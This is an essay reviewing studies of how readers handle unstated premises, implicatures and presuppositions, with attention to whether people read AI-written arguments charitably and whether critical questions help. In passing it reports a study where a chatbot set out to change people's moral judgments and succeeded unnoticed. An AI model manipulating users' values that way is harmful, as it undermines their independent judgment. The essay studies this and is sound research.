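*The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies* (Lombardi Vallauri, 2016) gives the example of someone who asks a friend whether he is going to Benghazi next summer, and he replies that Libya is very dangerous at present. The listener infers the unstated answer, that he isn't going, from her own knowledge that people avoid dangerous places. This inferred answer is an implicature. Lombardi Vallauri argues that people resist when they notice someone trying to change their minds, and that an assertion makes the attempt obvious. An implicature seems to come from the listener, so she is less likely to challenge it.

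The linguist Anne Reboul suggested in 2011 that implicit communication may have evolved because it made manipulation easier. *Vagueness as an implicit-encoding persuasive strategy* (Mannaioli, Ansani and colleagues, 2024) connects her idea with the egocentric bias, people's tendency to trust their own conclusions more than other people's.

Lombardi Vallauri takes examples from Italy's 2006 election campaign. The Right's posters included "Inheritance tax again? No, thanks" and "Illegal immigrants at will? No, thanks". A party has little reason to reject a policy that nobody proposes, so readers would infer that the Left planned both. The Left's programme didn't contain them, at least not in such a bold form, and a direct accusation would have made the Right look bad. The Left used the same method in its slogan "Without nursery schools, families can't grow", which is a truism unless the Right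 is about to cut nursery schools.

Lombardi Vallauri thinks the posters may have convinced millions of people, but he analysed the slogans without testing them on voters. The claim that voters would have resisted the accusation if it had been spelled out is therefore a prediction. Voters who distrusted the Right might also have drawn a different conclusion from its posters, for example that it was trying to scare them.

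Mannaioli and colleagues cite a 2018 experimental study by Mazzarella and others, in which people were more likely to trust a speaker who had implied something false than one who had asserted or presupposed it. Implying a false claim would therefore be useful to a speaker who wants to mislead people and keep their trust. The study doesn't show that people believe an implied claim more readily than a stated one.

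### Vague wording and reading speed

Vague wording also leaves something for the reader to add. IKEA's slogan "The wonderful everyday" could refer to low prices, good design or sturdy furniture. A customer may think of whichever she values, or she may think of nothing in particular and move on with a pleasant impression. Mannaioli and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether readers look for the details.

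They recruited 392 Italian speakers online and kept 302 after removing people who answered too many questions wrongly, took too long or had too few usable reading times. Each participant read 33 texts of about 30 words and pressed a button after finishing each one. In one text, Francesco is setting the table for his brother's birthday. It came in three versions, and the last column shows the average reading time for all texts of each kind, on a scale adjusted for each person's usual speed:

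| Version | The situation | What Francesco fetches | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague throughout | Many guests, few glasses | Some glasses | 0.498 |
| Precise situation, vague ending | Ten people, eight glasses | Some glasses | 0.502 |
| Precise throughout | Ten people, eight glasses | Two glasses | 0.505 |

People read the entirely vague texts significantly faster than either of the other kinds. If they had tried to work out what the vague words referred to, these texts should have taken longer to read. Mannaioli and colleagues conclude that readers process vague expressions shallowly and so are less likely to object to them.

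The result is weaker than it looks. The researchers timed whole texts, and the entirely vague version also describes the situation differently. Readers may take longer over "Ten people, eight glasses" because they stop to subtract. In the cleanest comparison, only the ending changed, from "some glasses" to "two glasses", and the difference in reading time was not significant (p = 0.11). The experiment also didn't measure persuasion, and readers had little reason to dispute how many glasses Francesco fetched.

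Taken at face value, the result fits poorly with the completion account. Mannaioli and colleagues offer it as evidence that vagueness persuades, and it may be, but it suggests that vague texts persuade because readers don't fill in what is missing. More careful reading didn't seem to change this. The pattern was much the same whether participants answered a comprehension question after every text, after six texts or after none. But the questions weren't specifically about the vague phrases, so participants had no special reason to fill them in.

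### When readers do build a bridge

Readers do add missing premises when they can't make sense of a text without them. Revlin and Hegarty (1996), in *Resolving Anaphoric Reference*, timed university students as they read pairs of sentences such as "Juan is a shortstop. Maria is athletic too." (A shortstop is a fielder in baseball.) The word "too" makes sense only if somebody else is athletic, and the only candidate is Juan. To reach that conclusion, the reader needs the premise that shortstops are athletic. Psychologists call this a bridging inference, and Revlin and Hegarty describe it as solving an enthymeme:

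- Stated premise: Juan is a shortstop.
- Missing premise: Shortstops are athletic.
- Conclusion: Juan is athletic.

The students took 846 milliseconds longer to read sentence pairs with a linking word like "too" than pairs without one, far more than reading one short word would take. They also looked back more often, mostly at the part of the first sentence that the inference starts from, such as "shortstop". Afterwards, they were faster and more accurate at checking statements that matched the proposed inferences. This is good evidence that people can supply a missing premise while reading, without being asked.

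But the word "too" left the students little choice but to supply the missing premise. Without it, the two sentences are separate facts about Juan and Maria, and the students read them without stopping to connect them. The premise was also common knowledge, so they only had to remember it. And they didn't have to decide whether Juan was athletic, because "too" presupposes that he was.

The assistant's argument for the road charge contains "because", which also signals a link. A reader has to understand that the assistant offers the forecast as a reason for the charge, which requires at most the bare conditional. Even a firm opponent of the charge can understand the sentence without choosing between the average-benefit premise and the fairness premise.

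### Accepting a presupposition

Many experiments on implicit content concern presuppositions, and accepting a presupposition is different from supplying a premise. The advice to "stop subsidising drivers" presupposes that drivers are subsidised. A reader who has never heard of a subsidy may accept that there is one, which linguists call accommodation. She doesn't have to put the claim into words or choose it from many candidates, as she would to supply the missing premise about the road charge.

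A false presupposition also has a different effect from a false missing premise. According to Kissine and Pantazi's *Pragmatic Accommodation*, nearly all theories hold that a sentence can't count as true or false until its presupposition is established. If the city doesn't subsidise drivers, it makes little sense to tell it to stop. By contrast, if the average-benefit premise is false, the argument no longer supports the charge, but the commuting forecast can still be true and the charge can still be a good idea for some other reason.

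The best-known experiments show how easily people overlook a false presupposition. When researchers asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, almost everyone answered two, although the Ark was Noah's. Lombardi Vallauri also recounts that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed people a short film of a car accident and asked questions that presupposed things the film had not shown. Most viewers gave wrong answers that fitted the false presuppositions.

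These experiments tested attention and memory. Thoma, Becker and Kißler (2023), in *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them*, tested persuasiveness. In three experiments, German readers rated advertisements or political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some versions contained a word that triggers a presupposition. "You too can replace plastic bottles", for instance, presupposes that other people can. The sentence before it either supported the presupposition or left it unsupported. The table shows how much the trigger changed the ratings:

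| Trigger | Participants | Without support | With support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too", in advertisements for green products | 124 | +0.23 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| "Again", in advertisements for health products | 83 | +0.33 | −0.26 |
| Verbs such as "know", in political statements | 76 | +0.59 | +0.05 (not significant) |

Presuppositions made a text seem more persuasive only when readers had to accommodate them. In the political experiment, readers also spent longer on the statements that required this, about 3.8 seconds compared with 2.6 when the previous sentence had prepared them. Lombardi Vallauri holds that presuppositions persuade because people process them with little effort, but here they were most persuasive where readers worked hardest. Thoma and colleagues suggest that his view could still hold if the extra work leaves less attention for criticism. They acknowledge that they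 measured how persuasive people found the texts, not whether anyone changed their mind.

Researchers still disagree about how readily people accommodate presuppositions. Kissine and Pantazi think accommodation is not automatic. They note that linguistic experiments find differences between types of trigger, while a tradition in social psychology suggests that people accept even false presuppositions automatically. Either way, a reader who doesn't question "stop subsidising" has accepted a claim already in the sentence, and we can't infer from this that she would supply a missing premise herself.

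### Taking the argument as it stands

The most direct test of the face-value account is to remove a premise from an argument and see what changes. *Processing Syllogisms And Enthymemes In Relation To Their Logical And Pragmatic Function* (Voss and Van Dyke, 2002) reports two experiments that did this, each with 96 participants. They compared syllogisms (here, arguments with two premises and a conclusion) with enthymemes made by deleting one premise.

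The first experiment used arguments about controversial subjects such as abortion, capital punishment and assisted suicide. One syllogism about guns was:

- Premise: Helping to reduce violent crimes should be required by law.
- Premise: Handgun registration can help reduce violent crimes.
- Conclusion: Handgun registration should be required by law.

The enthymeme left out the top line, so, like the road-charge argument, it had a factual reason and a "should" in the conclusion but lacked the sweeping value premise that connects them. In the weak version, the reason for registration was that it lets the government know where most hunters live.

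Half of the participants rated how logically sound the arguments were, from 1 to 6, and the other half rated how persuasive they were. Within each half, some people read syllogisms and others read enthymemes. The averages were:

| | Value premise omitted | Value premise stated |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | 3.28 | 3.60 |
| Persuasiveness | 3.29 | 3.42 |

All the syllogisms were valid, so anyone who added the right premise to an enthymeme should have found it as sound as the full syllogism. But many people gave the enthymemes a 1 for soundness, and the other ratings were spread almost evenly from 2 to 6, as if people had no clear basis for deciding. Voss and Van Dyke infer that participants didn't add the premise and probably judged the content of what they read.

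The averages alone are weak evidence for this. The complete syllogisms were all valid but scored only 3.60 out of 6 for soundness, which means that many participants can't have been rating validity. Few had taken a course in logic. If people rate how sensible an argument sounds, they may give an incomplete one a middling score whether or not they have supplied the missing premise.

Voss and Van Dyke also asked college students, in an informal study, to judge the soundness of an enthymeme. The students didn't supply the missing premise, and usually couldn't even when asked for it. Voss and Van Dyke give no numbers. The students might have relied on a premise without being able to state it, but they would then have found it hard to examine. Recognising a missing premise seems to be easier. When Habernal and colleagues gave people two candidates, they scored about 80% on average.

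### What an added premise does

The second experiment gives clearer evidence. Participants rated the strength of 40 arguments from 1 to 10, and again half read syllogisms and half read enthymemes. This time, half of the syllogisms were invalid because the extra premise didn't connect the reason to the conclusion. An invalid version of the road-charge argument might add that anything that cuts average commuting time is popular with employers, which supports the conclusion only if the city should do what employers like.

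Syllogisms scored 6.08 on average and enthymemes 5.22. Weak arguments gained more from the extra premise, rising from 4.01 to 5.41, while strong ones rose only from 6.44 to 6.75. Participants who read enthymemes therefore distinguished strong arguments from weak ones better than those who read syllogisms.

There seems to be a misprint in the results on validity. The paper gives 6.75 and 5.41 as the averages for strong and weak syllogisms, then gives the same two numbers for valid and invalid ones. They fit the overall averages for strong and weak arguments exactly, but not those for validity. The overall averages were 6.19 for arguments with a valid syllogism and 5.11 for the others, and each combines equal numbers of people who read the syllogisms and people who read the matching enthymemes. The enthymemes averaged 5.21 and 5.24, so the averages for syllogisms should be:

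valid: 2 × 6.19 − 5.21 = 7.17

invalid: 2 × 5.11 − 5.24 = 4.98

The correction changes one of the paper's conclusions. Voss and Van Dyke remark with some surprise that even invalid syllogisms were rated higher than enthymemes, and suggest that having all three parts makes an argument look stronger. With the corrected figures, invalid syllogisms score slightly lower than the matching enthymemes (4.98 against 5.24). Adding a premise raised an argument's rating only when it completed the argument, and then by almost two points.

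This makes the experiment better evidence for the face-value account than the paper suggests. If readers of the enthymemes had already supplied the right premise, stating it should have made little difference. They might have supplied a vaguer link and then rated the syllogisms higher for being explicit, but a two-point difference on a ten-point scale is a lot to explain that way.

The corrected figures also show how much a stated premise can help a weak argument. Strong, valid syllogisms averaged 7.82, so weak, valid ones must have averaged about 6.5, roughly the same as strong arguments with the premise left out. A tool that states missing premises could therefore make a bad argument look better.

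It is also hard to reconcile with Lombardi Vallauri's theory, according to which people should resist a doubtful claim more when someone states it. Leaving out the premise did not make arguments more convincing overall in either experiment. But the participants rated short arguments one after another, which is very different from glancing at a campaign poster.

### When each account applies

The two accounts conflict less if readers supply what they need to understand a text, rather than what an argument needs to support its conclusion. A poster against an inheritance tax would puzzle readers unless they assumed that somebody wants to introduce one, and "Maria is athletic too" would puzzle them unless they assumed that Juan is athletic. The road-charge argument makes sense as written, so most readers probably add nothing to it and may therefore miss a contested premise.

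Readers can still draw other conclusions from the argument. A reader may well draw the implicature that the cut in commuting time is big enough to matter and, as Lombardi Vallauri describes, take it for her own idea. She could therefore complete the argument's factual claim but accept its value judgment at face value, or not notice that the argument contains one.

The reader's goal probably matters too. Someone skimming an answer has little reason to look for a missing premise, while a councillor who has to defend the charge at a public meeting will want to know what its opponents could deny. But telling people to judge logic isn't enough to make them look. In the first experiment by Voss and Van Dyke, the enthymemes got almost the same average rating whether people judged soundness or persuasiveness. No one in either experiment was asked to defend or argue against a conclusion, which might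 be a better way to make people search for the missing premise.

Prior agreement with the conclusion is the least understood factor. Voss and Van Dyke measured participants' attitudes to each conclusion because people tend to give higher ratings to arguments whose conclusions they like. They adjusted the ratings to remove this effect, so their results describe readers as if they all had the same attitude. But a commuter who would have to take two buses has a good reason to ask why the average should decide the matter, unlike a resident who already wants the road charge and needs no other premise.

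The experiments by Thoma and colleagues provide only indirect evidence on this. Participants who cared more about the environment, their health or feminism generally found texts on that subject more persuasive, but greater concern didn't reliably increase the advantage of presuppositions that readers had to accommodate. Sympathy with a message may therefore raise its rating without changing how people deal with what it leaves unsaid. However, people can care about a subject and still disagree with a text's conclusion, and most participants scored above the middle of the concern scales, so the experiments provide little evidence about how opponents read such texts.

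## Do readers complete an AI's reasoning in its favour?

A resident who does supply the missing premise in the road-charge argument may choose one that favours the argument. She might assume the assistant made sure nobody would end up much worse off, and so support the charge. But suppose the assistant considered only the average effect. If it had stated its premise, that small gains for most residents outweigh a heavy loss for a few, she would have opposed the charge.

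The hypothesis is that many readers, like her, supply a more acceptable premise than the one the argument needs or the model used, and so accept a conclusion they would reject if they saw the real premise.

The hypothesis that readers complete an AI's reasoning in its favour could be false in several ways. Readers may not supply a missing premise at all, as most people seem not to with short human-written arguments. They may supply a premise that is no better than the real one. Or they may see the real premise and accept the conclusion anyway. Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not be specific to AI, because readers might be just as generous to a newspaper columnist.

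No published study seems to test the whole hypothesis. Several test parts of it, mostly with factual questions or very simple messages.

### Are people charitable towards AI?

Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, had 40 people play a guessing game in which they believed ChatGPT was sending them one-word clues. A typical screen showed a red square, a red circle and a third object, with the clue "red". The sender could have sent "circle" but not "square". A player who assumes the sender chose sensibly will therefore favour the square, while a player who takes the clue literally can't decide between the two red objects.

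Players divided 100 points among the objects to show how likely each was to be the intended one. They gave the intended object 60.4 points on average, where about 50 would suggest a literal reading. In an earlier study with the same game, players gave it 70.8 points when they thought the clues came from an adult and 56.8 when they thought the clues came from a four-year-old. So people were less charitable towards ChatGPT than towards an adult, although most said afterwards that ChatGPT was capable of the reasoning. These players had little experience with ChatGPT, and people who use it every day might respond differently.

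Research on irony suggests the same. When a remark doesn't fit the situation, a charitable listener may take it as ironic. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), participants were less likely to read such remarks as irony, and more likely to read them as errors, when they thought the speaker was an AI. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), which reviews similar experiments, explains that these inferences depend on assuming the speaker chose the words for a reason. A reader who doesn't assume this about an AI may see a gap in its argument as a mistake and not fill it.

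People can fill gaps in an AI's messages when they have the necessary knowledge. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people monitor four drones with a voice assistant. A briefing before each scene told them about some of the problems to come. One version of the assistant always gave the full alert, such as "drone 3, battery low". The other left out the drone's number if the briefing had given the listener reason to expect the problem. People understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones. They also detected more problems with the shorter version, which used the time it saved to report additional problems.

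The drone experiment had no human speaker for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people are more charitable towards an AI than towards a person. The gaps in its alerts were also easy to fill, because each alert had one correct completion, which the briefing had supplied. A resident reading about the road charge has no briefing on how the assistant weighs losses against gains, and nothing will show her the mistake if she guesses wrong.

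### What readers think the model relied on

Readers can also be wrong about the premise the model used. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a chain of thought influenced later parts. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the texts while solving school arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next step again. If the new step had a different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

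Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions about which of four earlier sentences had influenced a given step. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was the wrong answer on about 60% of those questions.

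In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the step to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the correct answer was the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." People seem to look for the connection that a sensible argument would have, as the hypothesis predicts.

The deletion test may be too strict, though, because it misses a sentence's influence when the same information is available elsewhere. The distance also appears in the original problem, so the model could still find it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. The test also concerns causal links between written sentences in arithmetic, not values that a model left out. Because Levy and colleagues used no human-written solutions, their results don't show that readers are more generous to AI than to human writers.

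Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measured how well people understood GPT-4 by asking them to predict its answers. Twenty-eight people saw its answer to a factual yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the same question a second time.

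One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive explanation that leads people to abandon a correct prediction. The participant had taken a reasonable principle from the explanation, but GPT-4's next answer didn't follow it. Someone who reads an assistant's case for the road charge could mispredict the assistant's next piece of transport advice in the same way.

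Language models that made similar predictions gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 points on average for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help predict a model's behaviour, but they also used models as the observers, so their results may overstate how much people learn from an explanation.

Many users don't realise that an AI's explanation of an answer can differ from the process that produced it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses described more or less faithfully how it had reached its answers, especially when it gave sources or numbered steps. The people who firmly rejected this all knew a lot about language models.

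### Accepting advice without completing it

People may also accept an AI's conclusion without doing anything about the gap. The best evidence for this comes from Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing him. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The table shows the share who said that pushing him was right:

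| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect whoever gave it, and including an argument made no significant difference. If people followed the advice because they had generously completed its argument, removing the argument should have weakened the effect. People could have invented a whole argument for the bare advice, but Krügel and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that advice gives people an easy way to escape a painful choice. They ran the experiment in May 2023 with answers that ChatGPT had written in December 2022, so it is weak evidence of how people respond to the longer, better arguments of current models.

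One result seems to support the hypothesis. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it was ChatGPT's rated it as more plausible (4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6) than those who thought it was a moral advisor's (3.79). The wording was identical, so the label must have affected either the ratings or who followed the advice. But the advice attributed to ChatGPT was also rated higher when it came without an argument (3.49 against 3.13), so a generous reading of the argument can't fully explain the difference. People may rate a chatbot's advice higher because they expect less of it.

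Explanations do matter for factual questions. In a second study, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult questions along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. When Theta's answer was correct, adding an explanation raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%. When it was wrong, agreement rose from 78.2% to 82.8%. (The wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

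The explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. After a correct answer without an explanation or sources, 71.4% said they would probably ask one, compared with 28.2% when the answer included an explanation. The figures for wrong answers were similar. If policy advice has the same effect, an incomplete argument may discourage readers from asking the question that would have revealed the missing premise.

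Visible flaws make people more careful. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For instance, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers didn't vary the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Even so, about seven in ten people agreed with an answer that the explanation on their screen refuted. Readers have much less to notice when a value premise is missing.

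Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' replies to AI answers in real conversations. About 369,000 replies followed an answer that made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, users disputed the answer or asked for support or confirmation. In the rest, they carried on without visibly questioning it.

Continuing a conversation without questioning the answer is weak evidence that a user read the reasoning charitably. If she replies to the case for the road charge by asking the assistant to draft a letter to the council, she counts as accepting the answer, whether she assumed the fairness premise, agreed with the average-benefit premise or skipped the reasons. She might also have checked the answer elsewhere. The overall rate also averages over large differences between conversations. Among conversations with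 at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned the AI in more than 70% of their replies.

Biswas and Lin also found that about 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or other authorities, while only 1.3% contained a web address. Their program overcounts such appeals, but the gap remains large after a rough correction. A phrase like "experts recommend" may encourage a charitable reader to assume that the experts considered who would lose from a policy.

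### Ratings of moral advice

People often like AI-written moral reasoning when they don't know who wrote it. In Garcia, Qian and Palminteri's *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), 230 people read answers to 60 scenarios, half written by humans and half by two GPT-3.5 models. For each answer, they guessed whether a human or an AI wrote it, then said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They agreed more with the models on scenarios that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge, and more with the humans on everyday questions with no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a sale before buying a computer.

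But in every type of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. This counts against the idea that people are especially charitable towards AI. They were guessing who wrote each answer, though, and may have attributed answers they disliked to a machine. Garcia and colleagues similarly suggest that people who agreed with an answer may have preferred to think a human wrote it. In the bridge experiment, where the researchers assigned the labels at random, advice attributed to ChatGPT was not significantly less influential.

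The preference for the models' answers is also hard to interpret, because the agreement score combines the verdict and the justification. Readers may have preferred the models' verdicts rather than their justifications.

Results from newer models are more favourable to AI. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked a representative sample of US adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without knowing which were which. The Psychologist reports that people tended to rate GPT-4's as more virtuous, intelligent, trustworthy and rational. But undergraduates wrote the human texts, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

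Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, used a stronger human comparison, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They had 900 people rate his and GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, the two differed significantly on every quality except nuance.

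None of these ratings measure which premises readers thought the advice relied on. A high rating could mean that readers supplied a more favourable premise, that the answer was clear and polite, or that it left fewer premises unstated. Showing readers the missing premise would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the three studies did this.

### An experiment that would decide it

A better experiment would show people the same incomplete argument, telling half of them that it came from a human adviser and the other half that it came from an AI. For the road charge, the only reason given would be the saving in average commuting time. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could find a transport planner willing to adopt the AI's text as her own advice.

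The argument has to depend on the average-benefit premise, but at present the fairness premise would also fill the gap. The researchers could fix this by telling every reader that the average resident gains from the charge, but that 2% of commuters would lose forty minutes a day without compensation. The fairness premise would then no longer support the charge, so a reader who still supplied it would be crediting the adviser with a standard that the advice fails to meet. To get evidence of which premise the model itself used, the researchers could choose an assistant that, in repeated tests, recommended whatever had the best average outcome and ignored heavy losses to a few.

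Participants would first say whether the city should introduce the charge, and then write down what the argument assumes. Writing the assumption first might make them look for a gap they would otherwise have missed. They should also be able to answer that nothing is missing, or that they hadn't thought about it. Independent raters who don't know which label each participant saw would then score how acceptable the written premises are, with the average-benefit premise mixed in.

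A second group would read the argument with the average-benefit premise stated, again under both labels. A third would read it with a harmless premise added instead, for example that residents prefer shorter journeys. The third group is needed because adding a premise can make an argument more convincing just by completing it, as it did in the experiments by Voss and Van Dyke.

The main outcome should be the participants' verdict on the charge, not their opinion of the adviser. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked to one chatbot that tried to change their moral judgments and another that didn't. Only the first changed their judgments, but they rated the two equally convincing.

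The table shows four possible results, with invented numbers. In all of them, the raters give the average-benefit premise 3.5 out of 7, and the last two columns show how support for the charge changes when the argument states that premise:

| Result | Rating of written premises, human label | Rating of written premises, AI label | Support, human label | Support, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra charity towards AI | 4.0 | 5.0 | 50% → 45% | 60% → 45% |
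| Equal charity towards both | 5.0 | 5.0 | 60% → 45% | 60% → 45% |
| Less charity towards AI | 5.0 | 4.0 | 60% → 45% | 50% → 45% |
| No completion | Few people write one | Few people write one | 60% → 45% | 60% → 45% |

The result in the first row would support the strong form of the hypothesis, that readers favour AI in particular. The second would show that people complete arguments charitably whoever wrote them, and that AI matters only because it writes so many arguments. The guessing game and the irony experiment would lead us to expect the third. If support stayed the same or rose when people saw the real premise, the hypothesis would be false for this argument, even if the premises they had written were charitable.

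Support falls as much in the last row as in the second, but here readers had added no premise and noticed the value judgment only when they read it. A fall in support alone therefore does not show that they had supplied a better premise.

The written premises aren't conclusive either, because people may invent them when asked. To check this, the researchers could show the average-benefit premise to the first group at the end and ask for a new verdict. If the written premises had influenced the first verdict, people who wrote a kinder premise should withdraw their support more often than people who wrote the average-benefit premise or nothing.

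The experiment would have to be large. In the first row, support falls by 15 points under the AI label and by 5 under the human label, a difference of 10 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, with support near 50%, the number of people needed in each of the four main conditions is about:

n = (2.8 ÷ 0.10)² = 784

The test would need more than 3,100 people for one argument, not counting the group that sees the harmless premise. Krügel and colleagues had about 160 people per condition, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 22 points. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with other arguments, including some whose missing premise nearly everyone accepts, since stating the premise should make little difference to those.

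## Does pointing out the premise help readers?

Suppose a program has worked out that the case for the road charge depends on the average-benefit premise. It can show this to a reader in at least three ways:

- Statement: "This advice assumes that a gain for the average resident is enough, even if a few people end up much worse off."
- Question: "Should the city introduce the charge if a few commuters would lose forty minutes a day?"
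- Counter-argument: "The city shouldn't introduce the charge just because the average resident gains. A commuter who gives up her car for two buses loses forty minutes a day, and other people's ten minutes don't repay her."

The statement gives the reader a sentence to accept or reject. The question leaves her to work out the principle herself, without attributing any particular one to the assistant. The counter-argument leaves her less to work out but also pushes her towards one answer.

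No published experiment seems to compare all three on AI-written moral or policy advice. The evidence on each comes from political debates, writing plans, logic exercises and school mathematics.

### Can a model ask the right question?

Argumentation schemes come with critical questions, which a program can generate by filling in a template. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) do this in *Critical Questions Generation* for the argument that raising the minimum wage would make the economy fairer. For the road charge, the template for practical reasoning would produce questions such as "Are there other relevant goals that conflict with shorter commutes?"

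Language models can also write questions without a template. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found that the two methods complement each other. Template questions were mostly about how an argument's premises relate, while the models' questions were more often about evidence and definitions. Asking for evidence is a good way to test the commuting forecast, but it doesn't test the value judgment.

A year later, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) published a test of this ability in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*. It uses 220 contributions to real debates, on subjects from US politics to airline rules. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled 4,976 questions about them as useful (the answer could challenge an argument in the text), unhelpful (valid but unlikely to challenge an argument) or invalid. They labelled 61% useful. In the last of three trial rounds, their agreement reached a kappa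 of 0.54, so even these professionals often disagree about which questions are useful.

Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 texts. The scores below are averages from three automatic methods, which match each new question to one that people have labelled:

| Model | Useful questions |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.4% |
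| Llama 3 70B | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 41.8% |

Each run had only 102 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores are also slightly too low because any question that didn't match a labelled one counted as not useful.

Models did far worse when they had to label questions themselves, without any labelled ones to compare. Their agreement with people was never above 0.1, barely better than chance. Rewording the instructions, adding examples and fine-tuning hardly helped. A model may therefore write a good question without being able to tell that it is better than another.

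The winners of a 2025 competition on the same data had this problem too. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one small model writes eight questions and another picks three. About 59.3% of the picks were useful, compared with 55.9% for picking at random and 93.5% for a perfect choice. Since more than half of the eight questions were useful, three good ones were nearly always available, but the second model often didn't pick them. Two of the team's three entries used GPT-4o for some or all of the work. The best of the three scored 67.6 after people labelled the questions that the automatic method couldn't match.

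Favero and colleagues improved the second model's choice of questions by telling it that repeated questions must be important. This makes sense in a political debate, but it could lead the model to pass over a contested premise that only one of the eight questions mentions.

*Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a chatbot that adapts the design to help people revise essays, showing them only one question at a time. Its second model selects questions first for relevance to a weakness in the essay, then for whether the writer can answer them without outside research. The question about commuters who lose forty minutes would pass both tests, because the reader needs no data to decide whether such a loss matters.

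Models from 2026 would probably do much better on this benchmark, but there seem to be no published scores for them. A higher score wouldn't show that the questions help anyone, and Calvo Figueras and Agerri leave the questions' effect on readers to future work.

### Do questions improve people's judgment?

The best evidence that it can help comes from *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), in which 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some received an AI's explanation, some received the relevant information as a question, and others received no feedback. Those who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than either of the other groups. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, the questions also made people more inclined to check other sources.

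The experiment measured whether people answered correctly, not just how thoughtful they felt. But its AI was always right, whereas a real program would sometimes ask about a premise the argument doesn't need. The experiment also tested judgments of validity, which have a correct answer, unlike judgments of the average-benefit premise.

Questions may be less useful to experts. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed six spine specialists a program that predicts how well treatments for back pain will work. The program displayed a question beside each prediction, such as whether the patient's age of 47 was relevant. The specialists didn't expect the questions to help them much, because they already considered some of the factors and thought others less crucial. They thought the questions could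 be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, and for novices who might otherwise just follow the prediction.

The specialists wanted questions they could answer and act on, about things outside their standard reasoning. So the same question could suit one reader and annoy another. A transport planner has probably heard at every public meeting about people made worse off by road charges, while a resident may never have thought about them.

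Intelligence analysts use a key assumptions check, in which they list the premises behind a judgment and ask what would follow if each were false. There seems to be little experimental evidence on whether this improves the conclusions of analysts or policy advisers. The closest evidence on professionals comes from the interviews with specialists, which recorded their opinions rather than their decisions.

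### Stating what the AI assumed

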